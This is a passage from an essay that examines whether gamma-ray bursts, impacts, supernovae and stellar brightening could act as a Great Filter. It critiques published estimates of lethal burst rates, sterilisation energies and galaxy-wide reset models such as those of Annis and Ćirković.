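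The result for the outer galaxy depends on how metal-rich a star can be and still produce a burst. Spinelli and colleagues assumed a limit of 40% of the Sun's metallicity. Changing the limit to 30% or 50% moves the expected number of long bursts only between 1.5 and 1.0 at Earth's distance from the galactic center, but between 2.9 and 7.4 at 17 kpc.

Until about 6 billion years ago, metals were scarce and lethal events were frequent across almost the whole disc out to 10 or 12 kpc. Only the region beyond that was fairly safe, and it had few planets. As successive generations of stars enriched the gas with metals, bursts shifted to the outer galaxy, and the galaxy has become safer throughout Earth's existence. In the last 4 billion years, the best place for life has been the zone between 2 and 8 kpc, which also contains a large share of the galaxy's planets.

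Other researchers have reached different conclusions about where the galaxy is most habitable. Gowanlock and Morrison (2018), in *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy*, compare models in which the most habitable region today is most of the disc, a ring between 7 and 9 kpc, or the outskirts.

Recent work has not changed the estimated rate much. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, got 0.88 lethal bursts at Earth in 500 million years, but they took their rates from one of Piran and Jimenez's graphs, so this is not an independent estimate. It is also not a precise reading of the graph, because Sade and colleagues treated the graph as the chance of two or more bursts at a known rate, while according to its caption it shows the chance that the average number of bursts exceeds one.

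The table puts the estimates for Earth's distance on a common scale. The rows for Gowanlock convert his results for a billion years, assuming a steady rate.

| Calculation | Lethal long bursts expected in 500 million years | Chance of escaping them all |
|---|---|---|
| Gowanlock, bursts need few metals | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gowanlock, bursts follow star formation | 0.2 | 81% |
| Piran and Jimenez, central values | 0.2 | 80% |
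| Sade and colleagues | 0.88 | 41% |
| Li and Zhang | 0.93 | 39% |
| Spinelli and colleagues | 1.2 | 30% |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. If Stanek and colleagues were right that metals prevent long bursts altogether, the true number would be close to zero.

### Other galaxies and earlier times

Piran and Jimenez also claim that life can exist in only about 10% of galaxies. They reason that a safe galaxy needs at least a third of the Sun's metallicity, so that bursts are rare, and a disc larger than 4 kpc, so that some planets are far enough from the bursts. Galaxies that meet both conditions contain more than about 10 billion solar masses of stars and are about a tenth as common as the most numerous kind of galaxy.

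This is a count of galaxies, and most galaxies are small. In the distribution of galaxy masses that Stanek and colleagues used, galaxies above 10 billion solar masses hold about 80% of all stellar mass. So even if every smaller galaxy were lifeless, the bursts would have ruled out only about a fifth of the universe's stars as hosts for life.

Piran and Jimenez also conclude that life like Earth's was impossible anywhere until about 5 billion years ago, shortly before Earth formed. That time corresponds to a redshift of 0.5, a measure of how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light reaching us from then. They argue that bursts were more frequent before that time and that galaxies had no safe outskirts because they were only a quarter to a half of their present radius.

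Li and Zhang estimated the rate of lethal bursts in about 2.2 million galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They called a galaxy benign if a planet at its half-mass radius, within which half of the galaxy's stars lie, could expect less than one lethal burst in 500 million years. Many galaxies beyond a redshift of 0.5 were benign by this measure. Surveys miss many faint galaxies at great distances, so Li and Zhang also simulated a more complete population. About half the simulated galaxies were benign at a redshift of 1.5, more than 9 billion years ago, and about 10% were at a redshift of 3, more than 11 billion years ago.

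The test is strict enough that the Milky Way fails it. Li and Zhang expect 2.91 lethal bursts per 500 million years at our galaxy's half-mass radius, but slightly less than one at Earth. A galaxy that fails the test can therefore still have many planets as safe as Earth. Gowanlock likewise found that a large share of the Milky Way's planets escaped lethal bursts more than 5 billion years ago, except in the galaxy's first few billion years.

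Early galaxies seem to have been more dangerous. Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, added bursts, supernovae, quasars and close encounters between stars to a simulation of how galaxies form. They find that the most dangerous places were young galaxies forming stars rapidly in the early universe, and that the Milky Way today is a typical habitable galaxy. They looked for events far more destructive than ozone loss, so their results do not give a rate for bursts of 100 kJ/m².

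Barnes and colleagues also cite a 2018 estimate by Elizabeth Stanway and colleagues that high-energy events irradiated 18% of today's stars in the last 260 million years. If every star had the same steady risk, about 47% would go a billion years without being irradiated. The true share would be higher because some stars are safer than others. The share of irradiated stars was much greater in the past, but Piran and Jimenez's sharp cut-off at a redshift of 0.5 looks wrong.

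### Counting the planets that escaped

Piran and Jimenez suggest only that bursts could help to explain Fermi's paradox. By their own figures, bursts could not explain it alone. If the galaxy has 10 billion planets where life would otherwise produce a civilisation, and 60% of them escape lethal bursts for a billion years, 6 billion remain. Piran and Jimenez's odds for particular places imply a more pessimistic share, slightly less than a fifth, which leaves nearly 2 billion. Lowering the lethal threshold to 10 kJ/m² leaves a billion.

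Many planets avoid lethal bursts for longer than that. In the version of Gowanlock's model where bursts follow star formation, about 17 stars per square parsec at Earth's distance from the galactic center have avoided every lethal burst for 5 billion years, and the number is similar as close in as 2.5 kpc. The ring between those two distances alone contains about 3 billion such stars. If one in ten has a suitable planet, 300 million planets have avoided lethal bursts for longer than Earth has existed.

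A planet needs less luck if complex life can evolve again after a burst. If recovery takes half a billion years and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion, the formula gives an average of 3.6 quiet intervals per planet at Spinelli and colleagues' rate for Earth's distance from the galactic center. It gives about 1.5 at the Milky Way's half-mass radius with Li and Zhang's higher rate. Even 7.4 bursts every 500 million years, the highest number Spinelli and colleagues found at 17 kpc, would leave about one quiet interval for every 24 planets.

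Even without the metallicity correction, Piran and Jimenez's central estimate for Earth's distance would be 2.3 bursts in 500 million years, far below the nearly 29 needed to empty the galaxy.

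## What would kill all life on a planet, and what only sets it back

A gamma-ray burst that delivers 100 kJ/m² to a planet thins its ozone for about a decade and might cause a mass extinction. Killing all life, including microbes, takes far more energy. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) calculates which events in space could do this and how often they happen.

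### Why the oceans have to boil

Sloan and his co-authors took the tardigrade as their test organism. Tardigrades are eight-legged animals, mostly less than a millimetre long, and some can survive a few minutes at 150 °C, decades at −20 °C, and a radiation dose of more than 6,000 grays. (One gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram, and about five grays will kill most people.) They then considered what could kill such an animal in the sea.

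Darkness after an asteroid strike would starve organisms that depend on sunlight, but not those around volcanic vents on the sea floor. If a planet lost its atmosphere, part of the ocean would evaporate and form a new atmosphere, with liquid water still beneath it. Gamma rays cannot reach organisms deep in the ocean, because water absorbs the rays exponentially with depth, and Earth's ocean would be about 2.5 km deep even if it covered the planet evenly. A burst strong enough to kill tardigrades more than a few metres below the surface would deposit enough energy to boil the whole ocean.

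That leaves heat. Earth's oceans contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kg of water, and warming a kilogram by 1 °C takes 4,184 joules. Warming all of it by 100 °C therefore takes

E = 1.35 × 10²¹ × 4,184 × 100 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules,

or about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a century.

This is a low estimate of what sterilisation requires. It covers only heating the water to its boiling point, and turning the water into steam would raise the total about sixfold. It also assumes the heat spreads evenly through the ocean, whereas most of it would stay near the top.

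Boiling a planet's oceans would take about 4.4 billion kJ/m², or 44 million times the fluence that might cause a mass extinction. Fluence falls with the square of distance, so a burst would have to be about 6,600 times closer to boil the oceans than to cause a mass extinction. The typical burst in the ozone studies, lethal out to 2 kpc (about 6,500 light years), could boil an ocean only from within about one light year.

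### How often something could boil them

Sloan and colleagues worked out what it would take for each kind of event to supply this energy. A parsec is 3.26 light years, or a thousandth of a kiloparsec.

| Event | What it would take | Published rate per planet, per billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | A mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg | At most about 10⁻⁵ |
| Supernova | An explosion within 0.04 parsecs | About 0.01 near the galactic centre, less elsewhere |
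| Gamma-ray burst | A burst within 13.8 parsecs, aimed at the planet | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Passing star | An encounter that disrupts the planet's orbit | 3 × 10⁻⁸ near the Sun, 10⁻⁶ on average |

An asteroid of that mass would be about 120 km wide. Nineteen known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are heavy enough.

The paper assumes that a supernova's shock wave carries all the energy of the explosion. Even then, a supernova as close as the nearest star, 1.3 parsecs away, would warm the oceans by only about 0.1 °C. The nearest star system likely to produce one, IK Pegasi, is about 45 parsecs away. Supernovae can damage ozone from much farther away than 0.04 parsecs, but Spinelli and colleagues found that this matters mainly within about 1,500 parsecs of the galactic centre.

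A passing star could throw a planet out of its orbit. The rate at which this happens is the density of stars multiplied by their typical speed and the area of the target they have to hit. Sloan and his co-authors use a density of one star per 1,000 cubic parsecs for the Sun's neighbourhood. The true density is about a hundred times higher, which raises the rate to around four in a million per billion years. The surface of an ejected planet would freeze, but life could continue around its volcanic vents. For the Great Filter, this is almost equivalent to sterilisation, because life under the ice of a sunless planet is unlikely to become visible across space.

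The paper concludes that the overall chance of sterilisation is below 10⁻⁷ per billion years, but its limit for asteroids alone is a hundred times higher, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The asteroid figure is also inconsistent, given per billion years in the text but for a planet's whole lifetime in a caption. The safer reading is 10⁻⁵ per billion years. Over the 4 billion years that life on Earth took to develop technology, that comes to 0.00004 sterilisations per planet, while emptying a galaxy of 10 billion planets would take an average of about 23 per planet.

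### A correction made twice

The gamma-ray burst rate that Sloan and his co-authors published is too low, given their other numbers. They start with 0.15 long bursts and 0.04 short ones per cubic gigaparsec per year. They divide by the number of galaxies in that volume and by the volume of a galaxy's disc, which gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ bursts per cubic parsec per billion years. A sphere with a radius of 13.8 parsecs contains about 11,000 cubic parsecs, so about 2 × 10⁻⁶ bursts should occur within that distance of a planet per billion years.

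That is more than 6,000 times the published 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sloan and colleagues seem to have multiplied by the chance that a burst with two beams, each 2° wide, points at a given planet, which would account almost exactly for the difference.

But the observed rate already accounts for beaming, because astronomers see only the bursts aimed at Earth, so correcting for it again counts it twice. Wanderman and Piran (2009), in *The luminosity function and the rate of Swift's Gamma Ray Bursts*, find about one burst aimed at us per galaxy every 10 million years, and multiply by 50 to include those aimed elsewhere, which gives one every 200,000 years. Piran and Jimenez, whose rates Sloan and his co-authors used, also say that those rates disregard beaming.

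Two other inputs are doubtful. The 0.15 is the constant that sets the height of Piran and Jimenez's luminosity function, not the total rate of long bursts. Wanderman and Piran put the total at 1.3, which would raise the result to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The distance of 13.8 parsecs seems too large. A burst of 10⁴⁴ joules, the energy the paper assumes, could boil an ocean only within 2.5 to 5 parsecs, depending on how one measures the 2° width of the beam. With the higher rate and the shorter distance, the expected number of such bursts per planet should be roughly 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per billion years.

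None of this rescues bursts as a sterilising filter. Even 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per billion years is about 400,000 times too low.

### The bombardment of young planets

Impacts were much more frequent when the solar system was young. According to Abramov, Medvegy and colleagues (2026), in *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World*, about 40 impacts large enough to vaporise the oceans probably struck Earth between 4.5 and 4.29 billion years ago. This is well above 23, so early bombardment at first seems a much stronger candidate than anything in the table.

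These impacts came very early, though. Six or seven fell in each 10 million years at the start, but there was at most one after 4.43 billion years ago. If they killed any life that had already begun, life still had more than 4 billion years to begin again.

They may not have vaporised the oceans, either. A large impact does this mainly by surrounding the planet with rock vapour, which radiates heat downwards at 1,500 K or more. Citron and Stewart (2022), in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*, simulated collisions with bodies 1,500 to 3,400 km wide to see where the energy goes. Extrapolating to smaller bodies, they estimate that an impactor would have to be at least 740 km wide to vaporise today's oceans. Its mass would be several hundred times the limit in the table, because much of an impact's energy never reaches the water. The impactors in Abramov and his colleagues' model are all smaller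 than about 700 km, so by this estimate none of them would have boiled away a full ocean. But the threshold is uncertain. If the pool of molten rock left by an impact heated the air efficiently, a body only 200 km wide might be enough.

Vaporising the oceans might not kill everything, because microbes could survive underground. Citron and Stewart think sterilisation would be certain only if the whole surface melted, which would take an impact by a body between 2,000 and 2,700 km wide. Some of their simulated impacts at the lower end of that range left more than half the surface unmelted. Ceres, the largest asteroid today, is less than 1,000 km wide.

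Abramov and colleagues also modelled temperatures in the top 300 metres of the crust. From about 4.4 billion years ago, some of this rock never again got hotter than 110 °C, which some microbes can tolerate. By 4.25 billion years ago, this was true of more than half of it. The model leaves out the heat of falling debris, so the true share was probably smaller, but the researchers still expect that some refuges existed.

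*Effect of a giant meteorite impact on Paleoarchean surface environments and life* (Drabon, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) uses evidence from rocks to describe a later impact, more than 3.2 billion years ago, by an object 50 to 200 times larger than the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The impact evaporated part of the ocean, darkened the sky and raised a tsunami. Photosynthetic microbes in shallow water probably suffered, while microbes in deep water and those adapted to great heat were less affected. The impact also released phosphorus, and the tsunami brought iron-rich water up from the deep ocean, so microbes that live on iron multiplied for a time.

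### Are tardigrades the right test?

Tardigrades are much less resistant to heat than the paper's criterion suggests. Their reputation for toughness comes mostly from a dried, inactive state that many species enter when their surroundings lose water. In *Thermotolerance experiments on active and desiccated states of Ramazzottius varieornatus*, Neves, Hvidepil and colleagues (2020) heated about a hundred animals of one hardy species at each of several temperatures. After a day of heating, active animals had a 50% death rate at 37 °C, and none survived 40 °C. Dried animals reached the same death rate at 83 °C after an hour, but at only 63 °C after a day. *An evaluation of thermal tolerance in six tardigrade species* also found that most active tardigrades survive only mild heat.

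Animals in a warming ocean would be active, and the water would stay hot for far longer than a day. Sørensen-Hygum, Stuart and colleagues (2018) add in *Modelling extreme desiccation tolerance in a marine tardigrade* that Sloan and his co-authors relied on land species, and that biologists know little about how much marine ones can endure. Their experiments support the claim that tardigrades are tough in general, but not that they can withstand heat. About a tenth of the marine tardigrades they dried on filter paper revived after a year.

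Replacing 100 °C with 40 °C cuts the energy needed to kill every tardigrade in the sea to roughly a third, which hardly changes the rates. A more serious problem is that killing every tardigrade would not sterilise the planet. *Living at the Extremes* reports that one microbe survives 130 °C. The limit is probably not much higher, because DNA in water breaks down above about 150 °C, according to *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats*. *Rapid metabolism fosters microbial survival in the deep, hot subseafloor biosphere* also describes active microbes in hot sediment deep below the sea floor, where rock would shield them from a brief heating of the water above. So sterilisation by an outside event should be even rarer than the corrected figures suggest.

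An event that killed every animal and left only such microbes would still make a civilisation much less likely to arise. On Earth, animals took more than 3 billion years to evolve from microbes, and many planets would not have that much time left.

### When a smaller blow tips the climate

Sloan and colleagues conclude that once life exists on an Earth-like planet, almost nothing except the planet's star will wipe it out. Their calculation covers only events from outside the planet, so it is not evidence against a Gaian bottleneck, in which the planet's own climate fails.

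An outside event could also set off such a failure, for example by evaporating part of the ocean and starting a runaway greenhouse. The paper does not model this possibility, but suggests that this might take about a hundred times less energy, and that such events would still be very rare.

If the threshold were a hundred times lower, explosions could reach it from ten times as far away, which makes the volume of space they could come from a thousand times larger. The chance of a gamma-ray burst close enough would rise to only about two in a thousand per billion years, but the rate of close enough supernovae near the galactic centre would rise from 0.01 to about 10 per billion years. An asteroid about 25 km wide would be enough to reach the lower threshold.

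A threshold that low is hard to believe. It corresponds to warming the oceans by 1 °C, and Earth has been more than 10 °C warmer than today without running away. The impact that Drabon and her colleagues studied was also well above it, and Earth kept its ocean. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to study the rocks if the ocean had gone.)

Whether a larger blow could do lasting damage depends on the climate model. Goldblatt and Watson expect the steam from an impact to condense again, but Bhatnagar and colleagues' model has a stable hot state at Earth's distance from the Sun, so a hard enough blow might push a planet into it permanently. This possibility is the largest gap in the argument that outside events almost never sterilise a planet. Even if a blow can do this, such events would not be a sufficient filter on their own, because those strong enough to matter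 are still rare outside the galaxy's core.

### What a burst does to complex life

If bursts almost never sterilise planets, they could act as a filter only by repeatedly setting complex life back. Sade and colleagues examine that possibility in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability* by asking when in Earth's history a burst could have killed humanity's ancestors.

A few millimetres to a few metres of water is enough to stop a burst's gamma rays, so complex animals in the sea would survive along with the microbes. On land, the rays strike only the hemisphere facing the burst. Even a burst as long as the four-hour one in 2011 would reach only 67% of Earth's surface as the planet rotated.

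Researchers used reconstructions of the continents over the past 540 million years to find out whether one hemisphere could ever have held nearly all land life. For each period, they searched for the smallest circular cap that would contain a given share of the land. The continents were most tightly clustered about 445 million years ago, and even then a gamma-ray burst from a random direction had only a 5.8% chance of covering 90% of the land. The chance of covering all of it never exceeded 0.06%.

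This part of the analysis matters less than the effort put into it suggests, because the gamma rays never reach the ground and the later ozone loss can spread far beyond the hemisphere the burst hit.

Sade and his co-authors argue that life did not face that longer danger for most of Earth's history, because until about 540 million years ago there was too little oxygen for life to have come to depend on an ozone layer. Other estimates make the ozone layer several hundred million years older, but the difference doesn't matter here, because humanity's ancestors still lived in the water then.

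The ancestors of human beings moved onto land between 375 and 350 million years ago. Between 300 and 250 million years ago they became mostly nocturnal or took to burrows, probably to avoid predators, and they did not return to daylight until after the dinosaurs died out. The dates are uncertain, so the researchers work with two estimates of the total time exposed:

| | First period in daylight (million years ago) | Second period in daylight (million years ago) | Total |
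|---|---|---|---|
| Longer estimate | 375 to 250 | 66 to the present | About 200 million years |
| Shorter estimate | 350 to 300 | 52 to the present | About 100 million years |

At an assumed rate of 0.88 lethal bursts in 500 million years for Earth's position in the galaxy, the expected number during the longer exposure is 0.35, which gives a 30% chance of at least one.

Sade and his co-authors then redraw Piran and Jimenez's danger zones, counting only bursts that arrive while such a lineage is exposed. For 200 million years of exposure, the high-risk zone, where more than 1.5 lethal bursts are expected, reaches only 1.2 kpc from the galactic centre. The moderate zone, where 0.5 to 1.5 are expected, extends to about 5.5 kpc. For 100 million years, these limits shrink to about 0.6 and 2.2 kpc. Earth is safely outside the moderate zone in both cases, and they conclude that bursts probably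 do little to explain Fermi's paradox.

The zones contain a larger share of the galaxy's stars than their size on a map suggests, because stars are concentrated towards the centre. In the disc that Piran and Jimenez use, about 11% of stars lie within 1.2 kpc of the centre and 72% within 5.5 kpc. With the longer exposure, most planets would therefore face at least a moderate risk.

Many planets survive a moderate risk. Where 1.5 lethal bursts are expected, 22% of planets escape them all, and where 0.5 are expected, 61% do. Even if nothing survived in the high-risk zone and every planet in the moderate zone faced that zone's maximum risk, about 30% of the galaxy's planets would survive, or 3 billion out of 10 billion.

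### The trouble with following one lineage

Humanity's ancestors had less exposure because they spent nearly 200 million years in the dark while dinosaurs dominated the daytime. There is no evidence that the ancestors of intelligent species normally do the same. A comparable lineage on another planet that lived in daylight from the time it left the water would be exposed for about 375 million years. At Earth's rate of lethal bursts, its chance of meeting one would be 48% instead of 30%. A species that became intelligent in the sea would hardly be exposed at all.

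Any observers who trace their ancestry will find a line that escaped every disaster. Because of this selection effect, the fact that our line was well sheltered is weak evidence that lines of descent usually are.

The larger omission is the collapse of ecosystems. Nocturnal animals may avoid the extra ultraviolet, but the plants they depend on are exposed to it all day. Sade and his co-authors ask whether our ancestors would have survived the loss of much of the life around them, but do not try to answer. They also repeat Piran and Jimenez's inflated figure for ozone loss, which overstates the danger.

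Neale and Thomas calculated a small drop in ocean photosynthesis, which suggests that some complex life would survive, although Abrevaya and Thomas caution that the long-term death toll is unknown. The impact 66 million years ago was more severe because it cut off the sunlight that the whole food chain depends on. It killed about three-quarters of all species and nearly every land animal heavier than 25 kg. Yet some small mammals survived, and so did about 90% of bony fish species, according to figures that Sloan and colleagues cite.

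### How long recovery takes

Sade and colleagues say life diversifies again within tens of millions of years of a mass extinction, but they cite no evidence. The fossil record broadly supports the claim. In 2000, James Kirchner and Anne Weil found that the appearance of new groups of animals typically peaks about 10 million years after an extinction.

Diversity can recover without intelligence, and the time intelligence takes to reappear depends on what survives. Earth's history gives one rough estimate of that time for each case. The quiet-interval formula converts each estimate into the spacing at which separate disasters would leave a galaxy of 10 billion planets, each habitable for 5 billion years, without intelligent life.

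| Most advanced survivors | Time Earth took from that stage to technology | Average spacing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 66 million years | 2 million years |
| Fish, but no land vertebrates | 375 million years | 13 million years |
| The simplest animals | About 500 million years | 17 million years |
| Microbes | Up to 4 billion years | 160 million years |

Milder disasters have to strike more often. Bursts of 100 kJ/m² belong in one of the first two rows, since fish and at least some land animals should survive them. Even at the highest rate Spinelli and colleagues found anywhere in the disc, 7.4 in 500 million years, these bursts strike only about once every 68 million years.

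Sade and his co-authors consider much less severe damage. They estimate that a burst would erase at most about 100 million years of progress, because some species in the water, underground or active at night would survive. They therefore suggest that evolution towards intelligence on land might stall if lethal bursts came more often than every 100 to 200 million years. But bursts happen at random, so the gaps between them vary. If evolution needed 100 million undisturbed years and bursts came every 100 million years on average, a planet would still have about 18 long enough gaps in 5 billion years. If both figures were 200 million years, it would have about nine.

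All these recovery times come from Earth, where intelligence did evolve. If that outcome was a fluke, a typical planet might need far longer to produce intelligence, and setbacks could prevent it even if they were rarer. Most of the filtering would then come from the improbability of intelligence, and disasters would add somewhat to the difficulty. Setbacks might also sometimes speed up the evolution of intelligence. Sade and his co-authors point out that a burst in the age of the dinosaurs could have killed the animals that kept mammals in hiding.

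### The star itself

Stars like the Sun slowly brighten as they age, and this physical process affects every planet that orbits them, regardless of luck. The limit for a runaway greenhouse, now at about 0.95 AU, will reach Earth's orbit when the Sun is about 11% brighter. At the Sun's present pace, this will take a little over a billion years. Earth will then lose its oceans, and no microbe near the surface will survive.

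Stellar brightening therefore meets two of the requirements that bursts and impacts fail. It affects practically every planet around such a star, and it eventually sterilises nearly all of them. But it comes too late to be the Great Filter. A planet in Earth's orbit has more than 5 billion years before it happens, and on Earth a technological species appeared about a billion years before that point. A civilisation needs far less time than that to settle the galaxy, after which the death of its first planet no longer affects whether anyone can see it.

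Planets farther out in the habitable zone have longer before their brightening star overheats them, and those around small red stars may have trillions of years. If intelligence usually takes 50 billion years to evolve, most Sun-like stars will overheat their planets first, but the obstacle then is how slowly intelligence evolves.

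## Whether bursts could hold back a whole galaxy at once

If each burst set back life on every planet in the galaxy at once, no planet could escape by luck, so bursts could be much rarer and still keep the galaxy empty. James Annis, an astrophysicist at Fermilab, proposed in 1999 that bursts have done this for most of the galaxy's history and are only now becoming rare enough for intelligence to evolve.

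### From 3 million years to 200 million

When Annis wrote, astronomers were seeing about 300 bursts a year. He divided these among roughly a billion galaxies in the observable universe, which gives each galaxy one burst every 3.3 million years on average. He expected bursts to have become rarer over time. The leading theory then attributed them to colliding neutron stars, which are the remains of massive stars, and star formation peaked about 10 billion years ago. He therefore let the rate fall exponentially:

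r(t) = r(0) × e^(−t/τ).

Here t is the time since the start, and τ, the decay time, is 2.5 billion years. Annis set the present at 15 billion years. The present rate follows in three steps:

1. The average of r(t) over the whole period is r(0) × (τ/t) × (1 − e^(−t/τ)). Since t/τ is 6, the average is almost exactly a sixth of the starting rate.
2. An average of one burst every 3.3 million years therefore means that the galaxy began with one about every 550,000 years.
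3. The rate has since fallen by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, to one burst every 220 million years.

The present interval depends heavily on the values Annis chose for the galaxy's age and the decay time. Elsewhere in the paper, he gives the galaxy's age as 10 billion years, which makes the interval about 45 million years. If we keep 15 billion years but double the decay time, as later simulations did, the interval is about 21 million years.

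Annis then assumes that every burst kills most land life throughout the galaxy. Fish have had 500 million years to develop tools and mathematics and have not done so, so he counts only the time that evolution needs on land. He allows about 100 million years for land animals to become complex enough to support intelligence, and another 100 million for intelligence to evolve from them. His evidence for the first figure is brain size. Birds and mammals have about ten times the brain mass of fish, reptiles or dinosaurs of the same weight, and they appeared roughly 200 million years later. (That gap alone would use up his whole allowance.)

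The two timescales now roughly match, and Annis compares the result to a phase transition, such as water freezing once it cools below a threshold. While bursts came every few million years, land animals never had time to become intelligent. Once the typical interval approaches 200 million years, intelligence can appear on many planets at about the same time. Annis thinks the galaxy is in the middle of this change and will be full of intelligent life in another 100 million years. On this view, civilisations have had only the time since the last burst to reach us, rather than the 10 billion years Fermi supposed.

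### The quiet intervals that should already have happened

Bursts come at random, so some long gaps should occur well before the average gap reaches 200 million years. Annis does not calculate how many. The expected number of gaps lasting at least T is the integral of r(t) × e^(−m(t)), where r(t) is the burst rate at time t and m(t) is the number of bursts expected in the following T years. With his rates and T = 200 million years, about five such gaps should already have passed. The chance that there were none is below 1%.

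About one of the five should have begun more than 2.7 billion years ago. If land animals existed anywhere in the galaxy then, a civilisation could have arisen about 2.5 billion years ago. Annis thinks settling the galaxy takes only 100 million years. He also doubts that bursts would kill an advanced civilisation, so in his view later ones would not have stopped it.

The model fits observations better if intelligence evolves more slowly than Annis supposes. If intelligence needs 500 million undisturbed years to evolve, the expected number of long enough gaps between bursts falls to about 0.5, and an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

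Hanson made a similar objection soon after the paper appeared, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Possible solution to Fermi's Paradox?* (1999). He called bursts a plausible component of the Great Filter but complained that Annis gave no way to estimate how large. Hanson argued that if life appeared quickly in almost every system and civilisations spread at a tenth of the speed of light, most of the universe would already be colonised, so bursts "can't be the whole filter". He gave no calculation either, but suggested that doubters could run a simulation.

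### Carter's argument that intelligence is rare

Later work on Annis's idea had a second target, an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter started from a coincidence. Human beings appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. The two times differ only by a factor of two, although nothing obvious connects the evolution of brains with the burning of hydrogen in a star. Carter considered three possibilities for the time that intelligence typically needs to evolve:

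- It is much shorter than a star's lifetime. We should then have appeared much earlier, on a younger Earth.
- It is about the same as a star's lifetime. This would be an unlikely coincidence between unrelated processes.
- It is much longer than a star's lifetime. Most planets then run out of time, and the few that succeed must do so before their star dies, often well into its life.

Carter chose the third, which implies that intelligence is very rare. He attributed this to one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a star lasts. The chance of completing n such steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so more steps mean later success. But the number of steps does not determine how rare intelligence is. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that a single sufficiently improbable step could make it extremely rare.

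If Carter is right, most of the filter is biological, and bursts explain little of it. But he rejected the first possibility only because he could think of nothing that would have greatly delayed our arrival, and repeated bursts across the whole galaxy would have done so.

### Resetting the clocks

In *Cosmic Irony* (2003), Ćirković used Annis's model against both Fermi's question and Carter's argument. He describes evolution on each planet as a clock that a galaxy-wide disaster can reset. The clocks run at different speeds, but none can have run for longer than the time since the last reset. A planet's prospects then depend on the period in the galaxy's history as well as on its star, and planets like Earth might be "rare in time, not in space". Carter was therefore wrong to treat the star's lifetime as the only relevant astronomical limit.

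Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić, both at the Astronomical Observatory in Belgrade, later simulated the idea. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009), by Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević, describes the simplest version, which follows a million habitable planets of the same age for 12 billion years. The program assigns each planet a random time it needs to produce intelligence. About 200 bursts occur at random, and their frequency falls exponentially with a decay time of 5 billion years. Each burst has a probability Q of resetting any given planet. The program counts the planets that have produced intelligence at least once.

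When Q is small, resets hit planets at different times, so few are held back together. When Q is close to 1, the count rises in steps about a billion years apart, because nearly every burst restarts nearly every planet's clock. Planets that need 300 million years can then succeed only during a gap between bursts at least that long, so the count rises mainly when a gap becomes longer than any before it.

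Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, modelled a billion planets with a realistic spread of ages and found the same pattern at a Q of 0.99. One of the level stretches included the present age of the solar system. Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, changed the range of times intelligence needs and tried values of Q from 0.1 to 1. The time intelligence needs is the least certain input, and the three versions treat it very differently.

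| Version | Time needed for intelligence | How the program draws it | Planets that need less than a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version (2009) | 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ years | Evenly on a logarithmic scale | About 125,000 of 1 million |
| Planets of different ages (2007) | 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ years | Evenly on an ordinary scale | About 90 of 1 billion |
| Shorter times (2008) | 10⁸ to 10¹¹ years | Evenly on a logarithmic scale | About 330 million of 1 billion |

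The last column follows from the ranges alone, before any burst occurs. In the 2007 version, intelligence is already as rare as Carter thought, while in the 2008 version a third of all planets could produce it within a billion years. We therefore cannot use these simulations to determine whether intelligence is common. They show that galaxy-wide resets could make it appear late even if it usually evolves quickly. That is enough to invalidate Carter's inference, and Ćirković and colleagues say they are not trying to prove that other civilisations exist.

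The simulations do much less to resolve Fermi's paradox. Each level stretch shows the number of planets that have already produced intelligence, and a billion years is ten times as long as Annis allows for settling the galaxy. The program leaves out settlement. Ćirković and Vukotić accept that a model without positions in space can weaken Carter's argument but cannot resolve Fermi's paradox. They later turned to models in which planets have positions. In *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, Vukotić and Ćirković (2012) argue for dividing the galaxy into cells whose states change according to probabilities.

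Other criticisms of Carter's argument don't involve bursts. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* proposes that Earth's surface became suitable for complex animals, and later for human beings, only after slow geological changes, most obviously in oxygen levels. This would also explain why intelligence arrived late without making it improbable, and geologists can look for evidence of such changes in rocks.

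### How much of the galaxy one burst can hit

Galaxy-wide resets require a Q close to 1. Vukotić and Ćirković suggest that Q can partly represent the chance that a planet lies within a burst's lethal range. They rely on a 2002 estimate by John Scalo and Craig Wheeler that a burst could kill complex organisms up to 14 kpc away. With that range, any burst in the inner 10 kpc of the galaxy would endanger the whole habitable region.

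Later estimates of a burst's destructive range are far smaller. Annis assumed that a burst releases 10⁵² ergs (10⁴⁵ joules). Spinelli and colleagues calculate that a burst of that energy delivers at least 100 kJ/m², the level that might cause a mass extinction, only within about 1 kpc. Annis calculated that a burst at the galactic centre would shine on Earth with a tenth of the Sun's brightness for a few seconds. Over ten seconds, that comes to about 1.3 kJ/m², less than a seventieth of the mass-extinction level.

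Annis suggested that damage to the ozone layer could make even this lethal, citing a calculation that halving the ozone would increase ultraviolet light 50-fold. But that figure applies only at 295 nanometres, a wavelength that ozone absorbs very strongly. Halving the ozone roughly triples total UVB, and a burst of 1.3 kJ/m² would destroy much less than half. Annis acknowledged that he was simply assuming lethality.

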